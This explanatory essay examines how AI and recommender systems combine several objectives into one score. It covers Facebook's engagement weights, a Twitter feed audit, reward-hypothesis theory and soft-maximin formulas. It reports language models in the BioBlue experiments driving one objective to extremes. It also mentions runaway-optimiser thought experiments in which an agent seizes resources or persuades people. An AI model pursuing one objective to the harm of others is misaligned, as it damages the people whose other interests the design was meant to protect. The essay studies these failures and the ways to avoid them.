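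According to the CNN report, carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA, Facebook set its weights by analysing experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. It predicted how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore reflected what kept people posting and did not depend on whether a comment was friendly or angry.

Facebook's own researchers soon warned of side effects. Hagey and Horwitz quote internal memos in which the researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties had also adapted to the formula, much as in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

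Some of this evidence is weak. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and BuzzFeed, which complained that the formula rewarded divisive posts, was losing traffic because of the formula. In Spain, insults and threats on political Facebook pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the clashes could have caused the rise. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

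*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the weight on every emoji reaction from 5 to 4 in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero and raised the weights on "love" and "sad" to 2. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active.

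If that finding is right, the earlier weight on anger made the feed worse without making people more active, and Facebook could fix this by changing one number in the sum. But Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time. It stopped counting single-character comments, for example, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Merrill and Oremus also don't report how large the improvements were.

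An article in Reason argued instead that the formula mostly promoted affection. People clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so with equal weights love contributed about 25 times as many points. This is a fair correction to the idea that anger dominated the whole feed, but it doesn't show that the weight on anger was harmless. The formula ranks each post by its own predicted reactions, and Merrill and Oremus report that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation.

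Other fixes met resistance because they might have reduced engagement. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped giving civic and health posts extra points for being likely to spread through long reshare chains, after tests showed that the change reduced false content. A team then proposed doing the same more widely. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook wouldn't launch the broader change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In effect, he treated engagement as a constraint on any improvement in quality.

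Facebook also cut the weight on reshares from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this may have backfired, because divisive posts attract comments, though he says nobody can know without more internal documents. In the example above, the political attack would still score higher, 1.55 to 0.50, if the weight on emoji reactions were zero.

The documents also describe an unbounded tradeoff. Facebook could demote a post it considered harmful by halving its score, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed because the average post scored a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and Merrill and Oremus report that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top. The fault was in the form of the score, which allowed a large enough amount of predicted engagement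 to outweigh the demotion.

These weights describe the feed up to 2020. Facebook has since changed its ranking several times, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a further reduction in civic content among these changes.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Outside researchers can rarely change a platform's weights, but they can compare its feed with a simpler one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of engagement. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the personalised feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which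 feed each came from.

Tweets in the personalised feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Users felt somewhat worse about those opponents after reading the tweets. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the personalised feed increased the time people spent on the platform, but users in the audit did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

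Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the collected tweets that the user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, although it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. This suggests that engagement is a poor proxy for what people say they want. The audit can't show how much of the difference came from adding the predictions together, because the two original feeds differed in more than their weights. A different formula based on the same ten predictions might also have favoured angry tweets.

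### Language models that let one objective run away

In products, the model and the formula are hard to study separately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose avoided this problem by giving language models several separate scores and no total. For *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which they revised in February 2026, they tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text simulations:

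- In the *sustainability* task, the model harvests potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more of it remains.
- In *single-objective homeostasis*, the model decides how much to eat in order to keep a bodily measure close to a target, while random changes push it up or down.
- *Multi-objective homeostasis* is the same task with two independent measures, A and B.
- In the *diminishing returns* task, the model divides up to ten units per step between A and B, and each further unit of either earns less than the last.

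Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model read the full history of states, actions and rewards and replied with one or two whole numbers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both mostly succeeded with a single bodily measure. In the sustainability task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much and GPT-4o mini too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini eventually repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20. It could have taken 5 at every step without reducing the stock, according to the paper's regrowth formula.

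The failures were much worse with two bodily measures, A and B. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for the first few steps, then began to eat too much for B. From step 31 it mostly raised the amount by five each time it ate for B, and by step 99 it was eating 325 units. B finished 10,978 above its target of 100, while A was only 3 above.

The rewards gave the model no reason to do this. Eating a unit earns 1 point, but when a measure is more than 10 above its target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit of the excess. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for eating and lost about 109,840 for the excess in B. A model that added up the scores would have stopped eating long before.

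### Dividing a thousand units

The diminishing returns task allows a similar check. A starts with a total of 110 and B with 120. Raising a total from T to T′ earns log(T′/T), where the base of the logarithm is 1.01. Over 100 steps, the model can add 1,000 units. If all of them go to A, the harvest reward is

log(1,110/110) ≈ 232.

If both totals end at 615, it is

log(615/110) + log(615/120) ≈ 337.

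There is also a penalty at every step for letting the totals drift apart. The table applies the paper's formulas to three runs that it reports and to the two calculated cases:

| Run | Final A | Final B | Harvest reward | Penalty at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A (calculated) | 1,110 | 120 | 232 | 494 |
| GPT-4o mini, with hint | 125 | 1,105 | 236 | 489 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no hint | 1,076 | 154 | 254 | 460 |
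| Claude 3.5 Haiku, with hint | 659 | 571 | 337 | 43 |
| Even finish (calculated) | 615 | 615 | 337 | 0 |

The hint was a sentence in the prompt saying that it is beneficial to balance the two totals. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that performance improved with the hint but failures still occurred. In the GPT-4o mini run in the table, the model started by splitting ten units evenly, and by the sixth step it was putting all ten into B.

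In the run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku's last ten units earned less than 1 point, while it lost 460 points to the imbalance at that step alone. The extreme solution therefore scores badly even on the plain sum. *BioBlue* differs in this from the ten-unit example, in which the optimiser emptied B because doing so raised the sum.

### Why the models might do this

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have learned to favour extreme solutions during training. If developers trained them on weighted sums, for which extreme solutions are often good enough, the models might favour such solutions even where they do badly. They did not test this explanation. Testing it would require comparing models trained on weighted sums with otherwise similar models trained on objectives combined in another way.

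A rival explanation is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own recent answers and stops following the task. The run that ended nearly 11,000 above its target fits this well, since 310, 315, 320 and 325 is the sort of sequence a language model would continue. Self-imitation also explains why many runs went well for dozens of steps before failing, but it explains less easily why the pattern began. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also propose that models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, or that long repetitive tasks gradually disturb their internal state.

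Removing the history from the prompt would be a useful test, because the tasks are simple enough to do from the current state alone. If the models then kept both objectives in balance, self-imitation would be the more likely cause.

The paper shows that these failures can happen but gives little idea of how often. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe them as emerging "reliably", yet they chose their examples by reading the logs and report no overall rates. Some runs succeeded throughout. Both models are also small and old, so the results are weak evidence about the agents companies deploy now.

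### Food, drink and gold on a grid

Related experiments included agents that learned the tasks through reinforcement learning. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, used *gridworlds*, simple maps on which an agent moves from tile to tile. The agents had a five-by-five area containing things such as food, water and coins. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms for about a million steps each, over 100 trials. He also tested GPT-4o mini, once per task, and compared them all with an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. These are the average scores when the layout changed between episodes:

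| Task | Random | Trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a target range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, with target ranges | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −183.42 to −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
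| Sharing food with another agent | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

Some trained agents were excellent at collecting food without limit, but none did clearly better than moving at random when they had to keep food within a target range. A fixed layout helped a little, and the best trained agent then scored −72.91 on the target-range task. The handwritten rules did far better, so the task was possible.

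These agents probably ate and drank too little, rather than pushing one objective too far. The scores combine the penalties for too much and too little, but GPT-4o mini's score for food and drink is exactly twice its score for food alone, and on the fixed layout two of the trained agents got exactly the same two scores, −92.75 and −185.50. Agents that never ate or drank would be expected to match in this way. If they had been overeating, the match would be a strange coincidence, since they would have reached the food at different times.

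## Whether the sum itself is at fault

The gridworld agents that hardly ate or drank scored badly on the totals their designer had set, and so did the language model that kept eating more. A better optimiser of the same totals would have avoided both failures, so the adding up was not to blame. Critics of weighted sums make a stronger claim. They argue that a sum can do harm even when every score is accurate and the optimiser works perfectly. Their argument has four premises:

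1. The optimiser can move far from the situation in which the designer set the weights.
2. The sum's exchange rate between two objectives stays constant.
3. The true exchange rate changes as an objective grows scarce.
4. The neglected objective can fall far enough to do serious harm.

If all four premises hold, strong optimisation of the sum can lower the true utility, but only when the available options also let the trade raise the sum. All four hold in the ten-unit example, but each fails in some ordinary cases.

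### Testing the premises

Many optimisers stay close to where they started. For example, developers who pick the best of a few small revisions of an assistant stay close to the version they had in mind when they chose the weights. Over short distances, a smooth utility is nearly a weighted sum. In the ten-unit example, an optimiser that can move only half a unit from (5, 5) lowers the true utility by 0.0017, while one that goes all the way to (10, 0) lowers it by almost 1.

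Sometimes the objectives also hardly conflict. In multi-task learning, developers train one network on several tasks, such as recognising objects and judging distances, and often add up its errors. If the network is large enough to do every task well, one version of it is close to the best on all of them, and so close to the best on the weighted sum for any positive weights. The weights start to matter when the tasks compete for the network's capacity. Good results for a plain sum on compatible tasks are therefore weak evidence that it will work when objectives conflict.

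The exchange rate between objectives is constant only if the designer adds raw scores with fixed weights. If the designer adds the logarithms of the scores instead, the result is still a sum, but a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10. Methods that change the weights during training also avoid a constant exchange rate, at least partly.

Whether the true exchange rate changes depends on the objectives. A delivery firm that wants to spend less on fuel and wages can add the two bills, because a dollar saved on fuel is worth a dollar saved on wages however large the bills are. The exchange rate between bodily needs does change. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point to a brain region that appears to register the value of possible rewards. The value it registers for food is higher when an animal is hungry, and the value for drinking is higher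 when the animal is thirsty.

Even with a changing exchange rate, the possible loss may be small. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of search agents, language models that look up documents before answering. The reward is the quality of the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents, also from 0 to 1. The bonus can never exceed 0.25, so the policy with the highest average reward has an average answer quality at most 0.25 below the best achievable. For example, if some policy reaches an average answer quality of 0.8, a policy with a quality of 0.5 and perfect searching can't have the highest reward, because its average reward is only 0.75.

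That limit applies only to the optimum, and training may find something else. When all the answers in a group are equally good, the bonus alone decides the update. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* presents this as useful, because the agent still learns something from a group of failures. But this is also how short guesses spread in the maths experiments. Before training, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often the bonus would reverse the order of two attempts. Other developers could run the same check with few resources.

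### One number or a straight sum

Critics often conflate two complaints, one about using a single number and one about calculating it as a weighted sum. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a single number can represent any consistent ranking that is complete (it covers every pair of options) and continuous (tiny changes in the scores never cause a sudden jump in the ranking). The number could be the lowest score, for example, instead of a weighted sum. Policies scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10) would then get 0, and a balanced policy scoring (4, 4) would get 4 and be chosen. No weights could select the balanced policy from these three.

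Bao and colleagues call the reduction of several values to a weighted sum the "scalar fallacy". They object that weighted sums can't reach the dents in the Pareto front, and they extend this objection to all scalars, but the lowest-score formula is a scalar and does reach them. As evidence of a structural fault, they cite the finding that about 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. That figure doesn't show whether the scalar reward was the cause, because a model that learned from insecure code would write insecure code however its developers combined the rewards.

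Some rankings cannot be represented by any single number. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of rankings in which one objective has absolute priority and another only breaks ties. Suppose safety has priority over correctness in this way, and both scores can take any value between 0 and 10. Each level of safety then needs its own stretch of the number line, with room for all the levels of correctness, and there are too many levels of safety for the stretches to fit without overlapping. If the scores are whole numbers, however, the weighted sum 11 × safety + correctness gives exactly the right order, because each point of safety adds 11 and correctness can add at most 10.

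Zhou and colleagues describe a different limit. Suppose each of two actions has the same scores in two contexts, but a rule that applies in only one context reverses which action is right. No weights can get both contexts right, because each action's total is the same in both. Every other formula that uses only those scores fails too, so the problem is a missing variable, not the addition. Zhou and colleagues accept that a sum may work once the scores reflect the context.

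One proposed test of whether a single number is good enough in practice requires it to rank actions much as human judges would. The action it ranks highest must also seldom break a constraint that applies. Both conditions must still hold under stress, such as adversarial prompts. By this test, a weighted sum might be acceptable for marking code but not for giving medical advice.

### The reward hypothesis

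The dispute over whether a single number can represent goals is older than language models. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one reward signal, an idea called the *reward hypothesis*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

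In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, separately claim that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for instance, has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other animals that might steal them. They regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising one reward. They write that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse utilities.

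Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one. Both sides have a point, since a problem with several objectives reduces to a problem with one if and only if a single number can represent the designer's final ranking of outcomes.

The evidence from hunger is consistent with both. A single reward can be higher for food when the animal is hungry, if it depends on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues allow that the brain may have a "common currency" whose exchange rates shift with context, which would be evidence against fixed weights but not against combining objectives into a single number.

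Their practical argument is stronger. An agent that receives only a total can't work out what to do when priorities change. If energy prices double, a taxi that has learned separately about travel time, safety and energy use can switch to a suitable policy at once, while one that has learned only the total may have to start learning again.

Vamplew and colleagues also object on grounds of safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for each round pebble it collects and ends up building tools, persuading people and founding a company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this with the thought experiment in which an AI uses all available resources to make paperclips. The comparison is fair, but the fault in both stories is that the reward leaves out nearly everything people care about. Each agent has only one objective, so summing objectives can't be the cause. Separate scores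 would help only if the designers remembered to include the other objectives.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They describe a goal as a ranking of lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to possible histories of what an agent observes and does. On their interpretation, the hypothesis holds if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

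- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
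- *Temporal indifference*: adding the same step at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

People can reasonably reject some of these axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't express goals involving incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone who thinks that neither justice nor mercy is better, and that they aren't equally good either, rejects completeness. Someone who would accept no risk to safety, however small, for any gain in speed rejects continuity.

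### Rewards with and without memory

The first four axioms are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is the change in the utility of the history so far, and these changes add up to the utility of the complete history. The fifth axiom is necessary for a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current situation and action.

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that these rewards cannot express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists. Suppose a robot serves two courses, and its owner wants one hot and one cold, in either order. Each course earns a reward that depends only on which course it is and whether it is hot. The two good dinners together contain the same four items as the all-hot and all-cold dinners together, so both pairs have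 the same total reward. The good dinners therefore can't both earn more than the bad ones. A suitable reward is easy to find if the reward for the second course can depend on the first.

A risk-averse agent also has to remember how much reward it has already received. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Suppose the designer values a total reward at its square root. An agent with nothing so far should take the 5, since √5 is about 2.24 and the gamble's average value is 1.66. An agent that already has 100 should gamble, because the gamble's average value is then 10.27, slightly more than the 10.25 from the sure option. If the state doesn't record the reward so far, a Markov reward favours the same choice in both cases.

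Skalse and Abate prove that this limit is general. Suppose two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and a reward keeps at least half its value with each step of delay. Then one reward's total is a fixed multiple of the other's, plus a constant. So no Markov reward can have a total equal to the square root or logarithm of another reward's total.

Silver and colleagues are still right that one reward can represent risk-averse utilities, because they define the environment as something that can respond to the whole history. Skalse and Abate also accept that a Markov reward can represent these utilities in some environments, such as those where each situation reveals everything that led to it. They object that designers would need to know the environment in detail, and that the reward would stop working in other environments.

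Another of their results makes the limits look less severe. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate nevertheless want a reward to rank all policies correctly, since training seldom finds the best one in complex environments. If training stops at the policy the reward ranks tenth, that policy should also be good by the designer's standards.

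### Utility before or after averaging

A designer with a curved utility also has to decide whether to apply it to each run or to the average over many runs. Suppose a tutoring program can give each pupil either 16 lessons in one subject, maths or reading, chosen by coin toss, or 6 lessons in each, with fewer in total because switching takes time. The school values a pupil's lessons at √maths + √reading, so each extra lesson in a subject adds less than the one before.

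| Plan | Average maths lessons | Average reading lessons | Utility of each pupil, then averaged | Utility of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 8 | 8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Six of each | 6 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The utility favours six of each when applied to each pupil, but favours the coin toss when applied to the averages, even though no pupil learns both subjects under the coin toss. Pupils are like the villages without storage tanks, so it is right to apply the utility to each pupil.

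Whether a reward can express the goal also depends on whether the utility applies to each run or to the averages. A reward with memory can always express a utility that applies to each run. Applying the utility to the averages can break the independence axiom. Here, a pupil with 16 lessons in only one subject has a utility of 4.0, which is worse than six lessons in each. Yet a coin toss between 16 lessons in one subject and 16 in the other ranks above six in each. No reward can reproduce this ranking, even one with memory, because the expected reward of the toss lies halfway between the rewards of its two outcomes, and both must be lower than the reward for six in each.

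Skalse and Abate prove a related theorem about ranking policies by their average scores on several objectives. If any Markov reward reproduces the ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For example, no Markov reward reproduces a ranking by lowest average score unless the same objective is lowest for every policy. Skalse and Abate suggest that an algorithm can still pursue a goal that no Markov reward captures, if the goal's formula is smooth, by adjusting the policy directly to raise the formula's value.

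Requiring a minimum average score on one objective causes the same conflict with independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small example. To illustrate with made-up scores, suppose a taxi operator wants as much speed as possible with an average safety score of at least 5. Plan A scores 4 on speed and 6 on safety, and plan B scores 10 and 2, so the operator prefers A. Now suppose the taxi stays in the garage on half of all days, which scores 0 on speed and 10 on safety. With those days included, A averages 2 and 8, while B averages 5 and 6. Both plans now meet the safety minimum, so the operator prefers B, which is faster.

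Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals of this kind fall outside their account of rational goals. An operator might answer that the rule is sensible if the law limits accidents per year, but passengers who ride on a plan B day have good reason to disagree, since the days in the garage don't make their trip any safer.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up

The strongest argument for sums comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how to combine what is good for each person into what is good overall. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states Harsanyi's theorem with three conditions. First, the overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, meaning the first four of the axioms above. Second, the ranking for each person does too.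 Third, a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. If these conditions hold, the overall value is a sum of the individual utilities, on suitable scales.

In the proof, the last condition means that the overall value can depend only on each person's expected utility. An even chance of two outcomes is worth halfway between them, both for each person and overall. So when each person's utility is halfway between its values for the two outcomes, the formula must give an overall value that is also halfway. Only a weighted sum, give or take a constant, always does this.

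The same reasoning applies to an AI system if objectives take the place of people, but it supports adding utilities, not raw scores. To find the utility of a safety score, a developer could give 0 a utility of 0 and 10 a utility of 1, then find the score that is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10. If that score is 3, its utility is 0.5, and the first three points of safety are worth as much as the last seven. In a sum of such utilities, the exchange rate between safety and other objectives changes as safety grows scarce, so the critics' second premise does not hold for it. The true utility in the ten-unit example is a sum of this kind.

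Philosophers and economists have questioned each part of the theorem. Greaves notes that Diamond and Sen doubted whether the overall ranking must obey expected utility theory. A parent with one treat and two children may think that tossing a coin is better than simply giving it to either child. Expected utility theory rules this out if the parent values only who ends up with the treat. Sen and Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that, before decision theory, "well-being" probably had no meaning precise enough to distinguish it from those utilities. Designers can mostly set that dispute aside, because they need a formula that ranks outcomes correctly, whether or not it measures well-being.

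The last condition is a more serious problem for them. Suppose half of one assistant's answers are both correct and safe, and the rest are neither. Half of another assistant's answers are correct but unsafe, and the rest are safe but wrong. The two assistants are equally likely to be correct and equally likely to be safe, so Harsanyi's condition makes them equally good. But users need answers that are both, and the second assistant never gives one. Greaves reports a similar objection from people who value equality, since they may prefer a gamble in which everyone does equally well or badly to one in which one person does well and another does badly.

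A designer can distinguish the two assistants by multiplying their scores for correctness and safety instead of adding them. If each counts as 1 or 0, the product averages 0.5 for the first assistant and 0 for the second. The product is a single number, and maximising its average is consistent with expected utility theory, but the product isn't a sum of separate utilities for correctness and safety. The gate that rewarded brevity only in correct answers works the same way, because the value of a short answer depends on whether it is right.

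## Diminishing returns and target ranges

The smallest fix for a weighted sum still produces a single number but transforms each score before adding it, so that each additional unit counts for less than the last. Economists call such a valuation a *concave utility*. A *homeostatic objective*, such as body temperature, needs a different transformation, because beyond a certain point more of it does harm.

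### Bending the ten-unit example

In the ten-unit example, a weight on A that was a tenth too high led the system to move everything it could from B to A. Suppose the designer makes the same mistake in a bent formula and builds the system to maximise

−(1.1e^−A + e^−B).

At (5, 5), a small increase in A adds 10% more to this total than the same increase in B, so the system starts moving units from B to A. As it does, further increases in A add less to the total and further losses of B subtract more. The gain and loss become equal at about (5.05, 4.95), where the system stops, so the error has shifted about 0.05 units. Even a weight of 100 on A would shift only 2.3 units, to (7.3, 2.7).

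The designer doesn't need to know the exact curve. This table applies the wrong weight to several formulas, assuming that neither objective can go below zero:

| Formula to maximise | Optimum (A, B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1A + B | (10, 0) | −1.0000 |
| 1.1√A + √B | (5.48, 4.52) | −0.0150 |
| 1.1 ln A + ln B | (5.24, 4.76) | −0.0139 |
| −(1.1e^−A + e^−B) | (5.05, 4.95) | −0.0135 |
| The lower of 1.1A and B | (4.76, 5.24) | −0.0139 |

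The best possible value is also −0.0135, to four decimal places. In the last row, the weight reduces what A gets instead of increasing it, because multiplying A by 1.1 makes A look better supplied than it is.

Applying diminishing returns to each objective before adding them can also select compromises that no weighted sum of the raw scores would. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Any weighted sum ranks a one-sided policy first, but adding the square roots of the scores gives 3.2 for each one-sided policy and 4 for the balanced one. If the balanced policy scored only (2, 2), its total would be 2.8 and it would lose, so selecting weaker compromises requires returns that diminish more sharply.

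### Logarithms, products and the lowest score

Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks options in the same order as multiplying the scores, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With n objectives, the nth root of the product is called *Nash welfare*, after John Nash's work on bargaining. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses it for agents that serve several people. It gives the hypothetical example of a delivery firm whose system neglects some districts. When the engineers raise the weights on those districts, the system neglects others.

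Nash welfare belongs to a family of averages. Each is calculated by raising every score to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the pth root. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches zero it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest score. For any p below 1, moving a little from a high score to a low one raises the result.

Maximising the lowest score is called *maximin*. Engineers often use a related method, Chebyshev scalarisation, in which they set an ideal level for each objective, multiply each shortfall by a weight and minimise the largest weighted shortfall. Lu and Jiang list it among the current ways of combining rewards for language models. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO to maximise a smoothed version of the lowest score, among other formulas, and proves that the method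 converges when the formula is concave. The proof assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to its answers, which is easier than adjusting the parameters of a real network.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper, look for a compromise between maximin and the plain sum. In their preferred formula, SFELLA, each score x contributes

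ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^−x otherwise.

A gain of 2 adds 1.1 to the total, while a loss of 2 takes off 6.4.

Here is how the formulas rank four made-up options, with the winner in each column in bold:

| Scores (A, B) | Plain sum | Sum of logarithms | Nash welfare | Lowest score | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, −2) | **28** | undefined | undefined | −2 | −2.96 |
| (20, 1) | 21 | 3.00 | 4.47 | 1 | **3.74** |
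| (8, 3) | 11 | **3.18** | **4.90** | 3 | 3.58 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 2.77 | 4.00 | **4** | 3.22 |

The plain sum allows a loss on B, and SFELLA allows a very small gain. Maximin gives up four points of A to raise B by one, and would give up a thousand for the same increase.

For positive scores, SFELLA ranks options exactly as Nash welfare would if every score were one point higher. Nash welfare ranks (8, 3) above (20, 1), but adding one point to every score reverses that order, so its rankings depend on where each scale has its zero. Nash welfare also makes no sense when scores can be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

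Multiplying the scores has the advantage that the ranking doesn't depend on units. If the designer measures B in units a tenth as large, every product grows tenfold and the ranking stays the same. The lowest-score rule would switch from (4, 4) to (20, 1), because those options would now score (4, 40) and (20, 10). A plain sum's ranking can also change with the units, but unlike the product's, it isn't affected by moving a zero point. SFELLA's ranking depends on both the units and the zero points.

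Bent formulas can also be much harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove that, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare, even when nothing in the environment is random. In their proof, the agent gives one item to one person at each step, and dividing such items to maximise Nash welfare is known to be computationally hard. Applying the formula to average scores makes the computation easier, but it has the same fault as the coin toss that gave each pupil only one subject. Fan and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of how much each person has received so far. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum.

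### Soft maximin on gridworlds

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA on four gridworlds from earlier research on side effects. The agent receives a performance score, mainly for finishing quickly, and a safety score for leaving its surroundings undisturbed. The researchers judge it by a third score, which it does not receive. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022), a later journal version, gives fuller results.

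In Breakable Bottles, for example, the agent has to deliver two bottles along a corridor. Carrying both at once is quicker, but the agent may drop one, which takes 50 points off the hidden score. In Unbreakable Bottles, it can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, the agent can take a short cut through doors that it should close behind it. In Sokoban, it has to move a box without pushing it into a corner.

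Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. They compared SFELLA with an equally weighted sum and with a rule that puts a minimum level of safety first. These are the average hidden scores after training:

| Task | Plain sum | SFELLA | Minimum safety first | Plain sum, safety × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
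| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The last column shows that a plain sum can solve all four tasks if safety has a large enough weight. The failures in the first column therefore come from a bad weight, and SFELLA's advantage is that it often performs well even with a bad weight. When the researchers multiplied the performance score by 100, SFELLA scored 36.0 in Breakable Bottles and 43.0 in Doors, while the plain sum scored 16.3 and 25.0. But when they divided the safety score by 100, SFELLA scored only 7.0 in Breakable Bottles, while the plain sum scored 26.4.

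SFELLA also made fewer mistakes while learning Breakable Bottles, averaging a score of 6.5 during training. The minimum-first rule averaged 1.8, partly because its agent sometimes picked up two bottles and then refused to move, since every way of finishing risked a drop. Smith and colleagues suspected that SFELLA did better because its curve is smooth. They tested this by rounding the safety score to increasingly coarse steps before applying the curve, and the average fell from 6.6 to 1.4.

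The two versions of the paper report different results for Sokoban. During training, SFELLA averaged 11.1 in the workshop version, about the same as the minimum-first rule, but −10.3 in the journal version. After training, it reached the full 40.0 only when the researchers multiplied the safety score by ten or more, or divided the performance score by 100. The exponential makes the formula very sensitive to scale. A loss of 1 lowers the total by 1.7, while a loss of 10 lowers it by 22,025. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for scores between about −3 and 3, and scores in these tasks varied much more widely.

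For the same reason, the penalty depends on whether the designer applies the curve before or after adding up the losses. Applying it to each of ten losses of 1 gives a total penalty of 17 points, while applying it to their sum gives 22,025. Smith and colleagues applied the curve to the agent's predicted totals.

Smith and colleagues also found that a curve can flatten too soon. An older formula, called MORE, adds up −e^−x for each objective, like the true utility in the ten-unit example, so gains well above zero hardly count. They compared it with SFELLA on a map with food, drink and gold, where collecting gold used up food and drink. When gold was worth 1.6 points per step, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it and the MORE agent spent 40, though the SFELLA agent ended with slightly less food and drink. Beyond a certain value, making gold more valuable even led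 the MORE agent to collect it less often, which may or may not be sensible depending on what the gold is for.

### A bent reward for a chatbot

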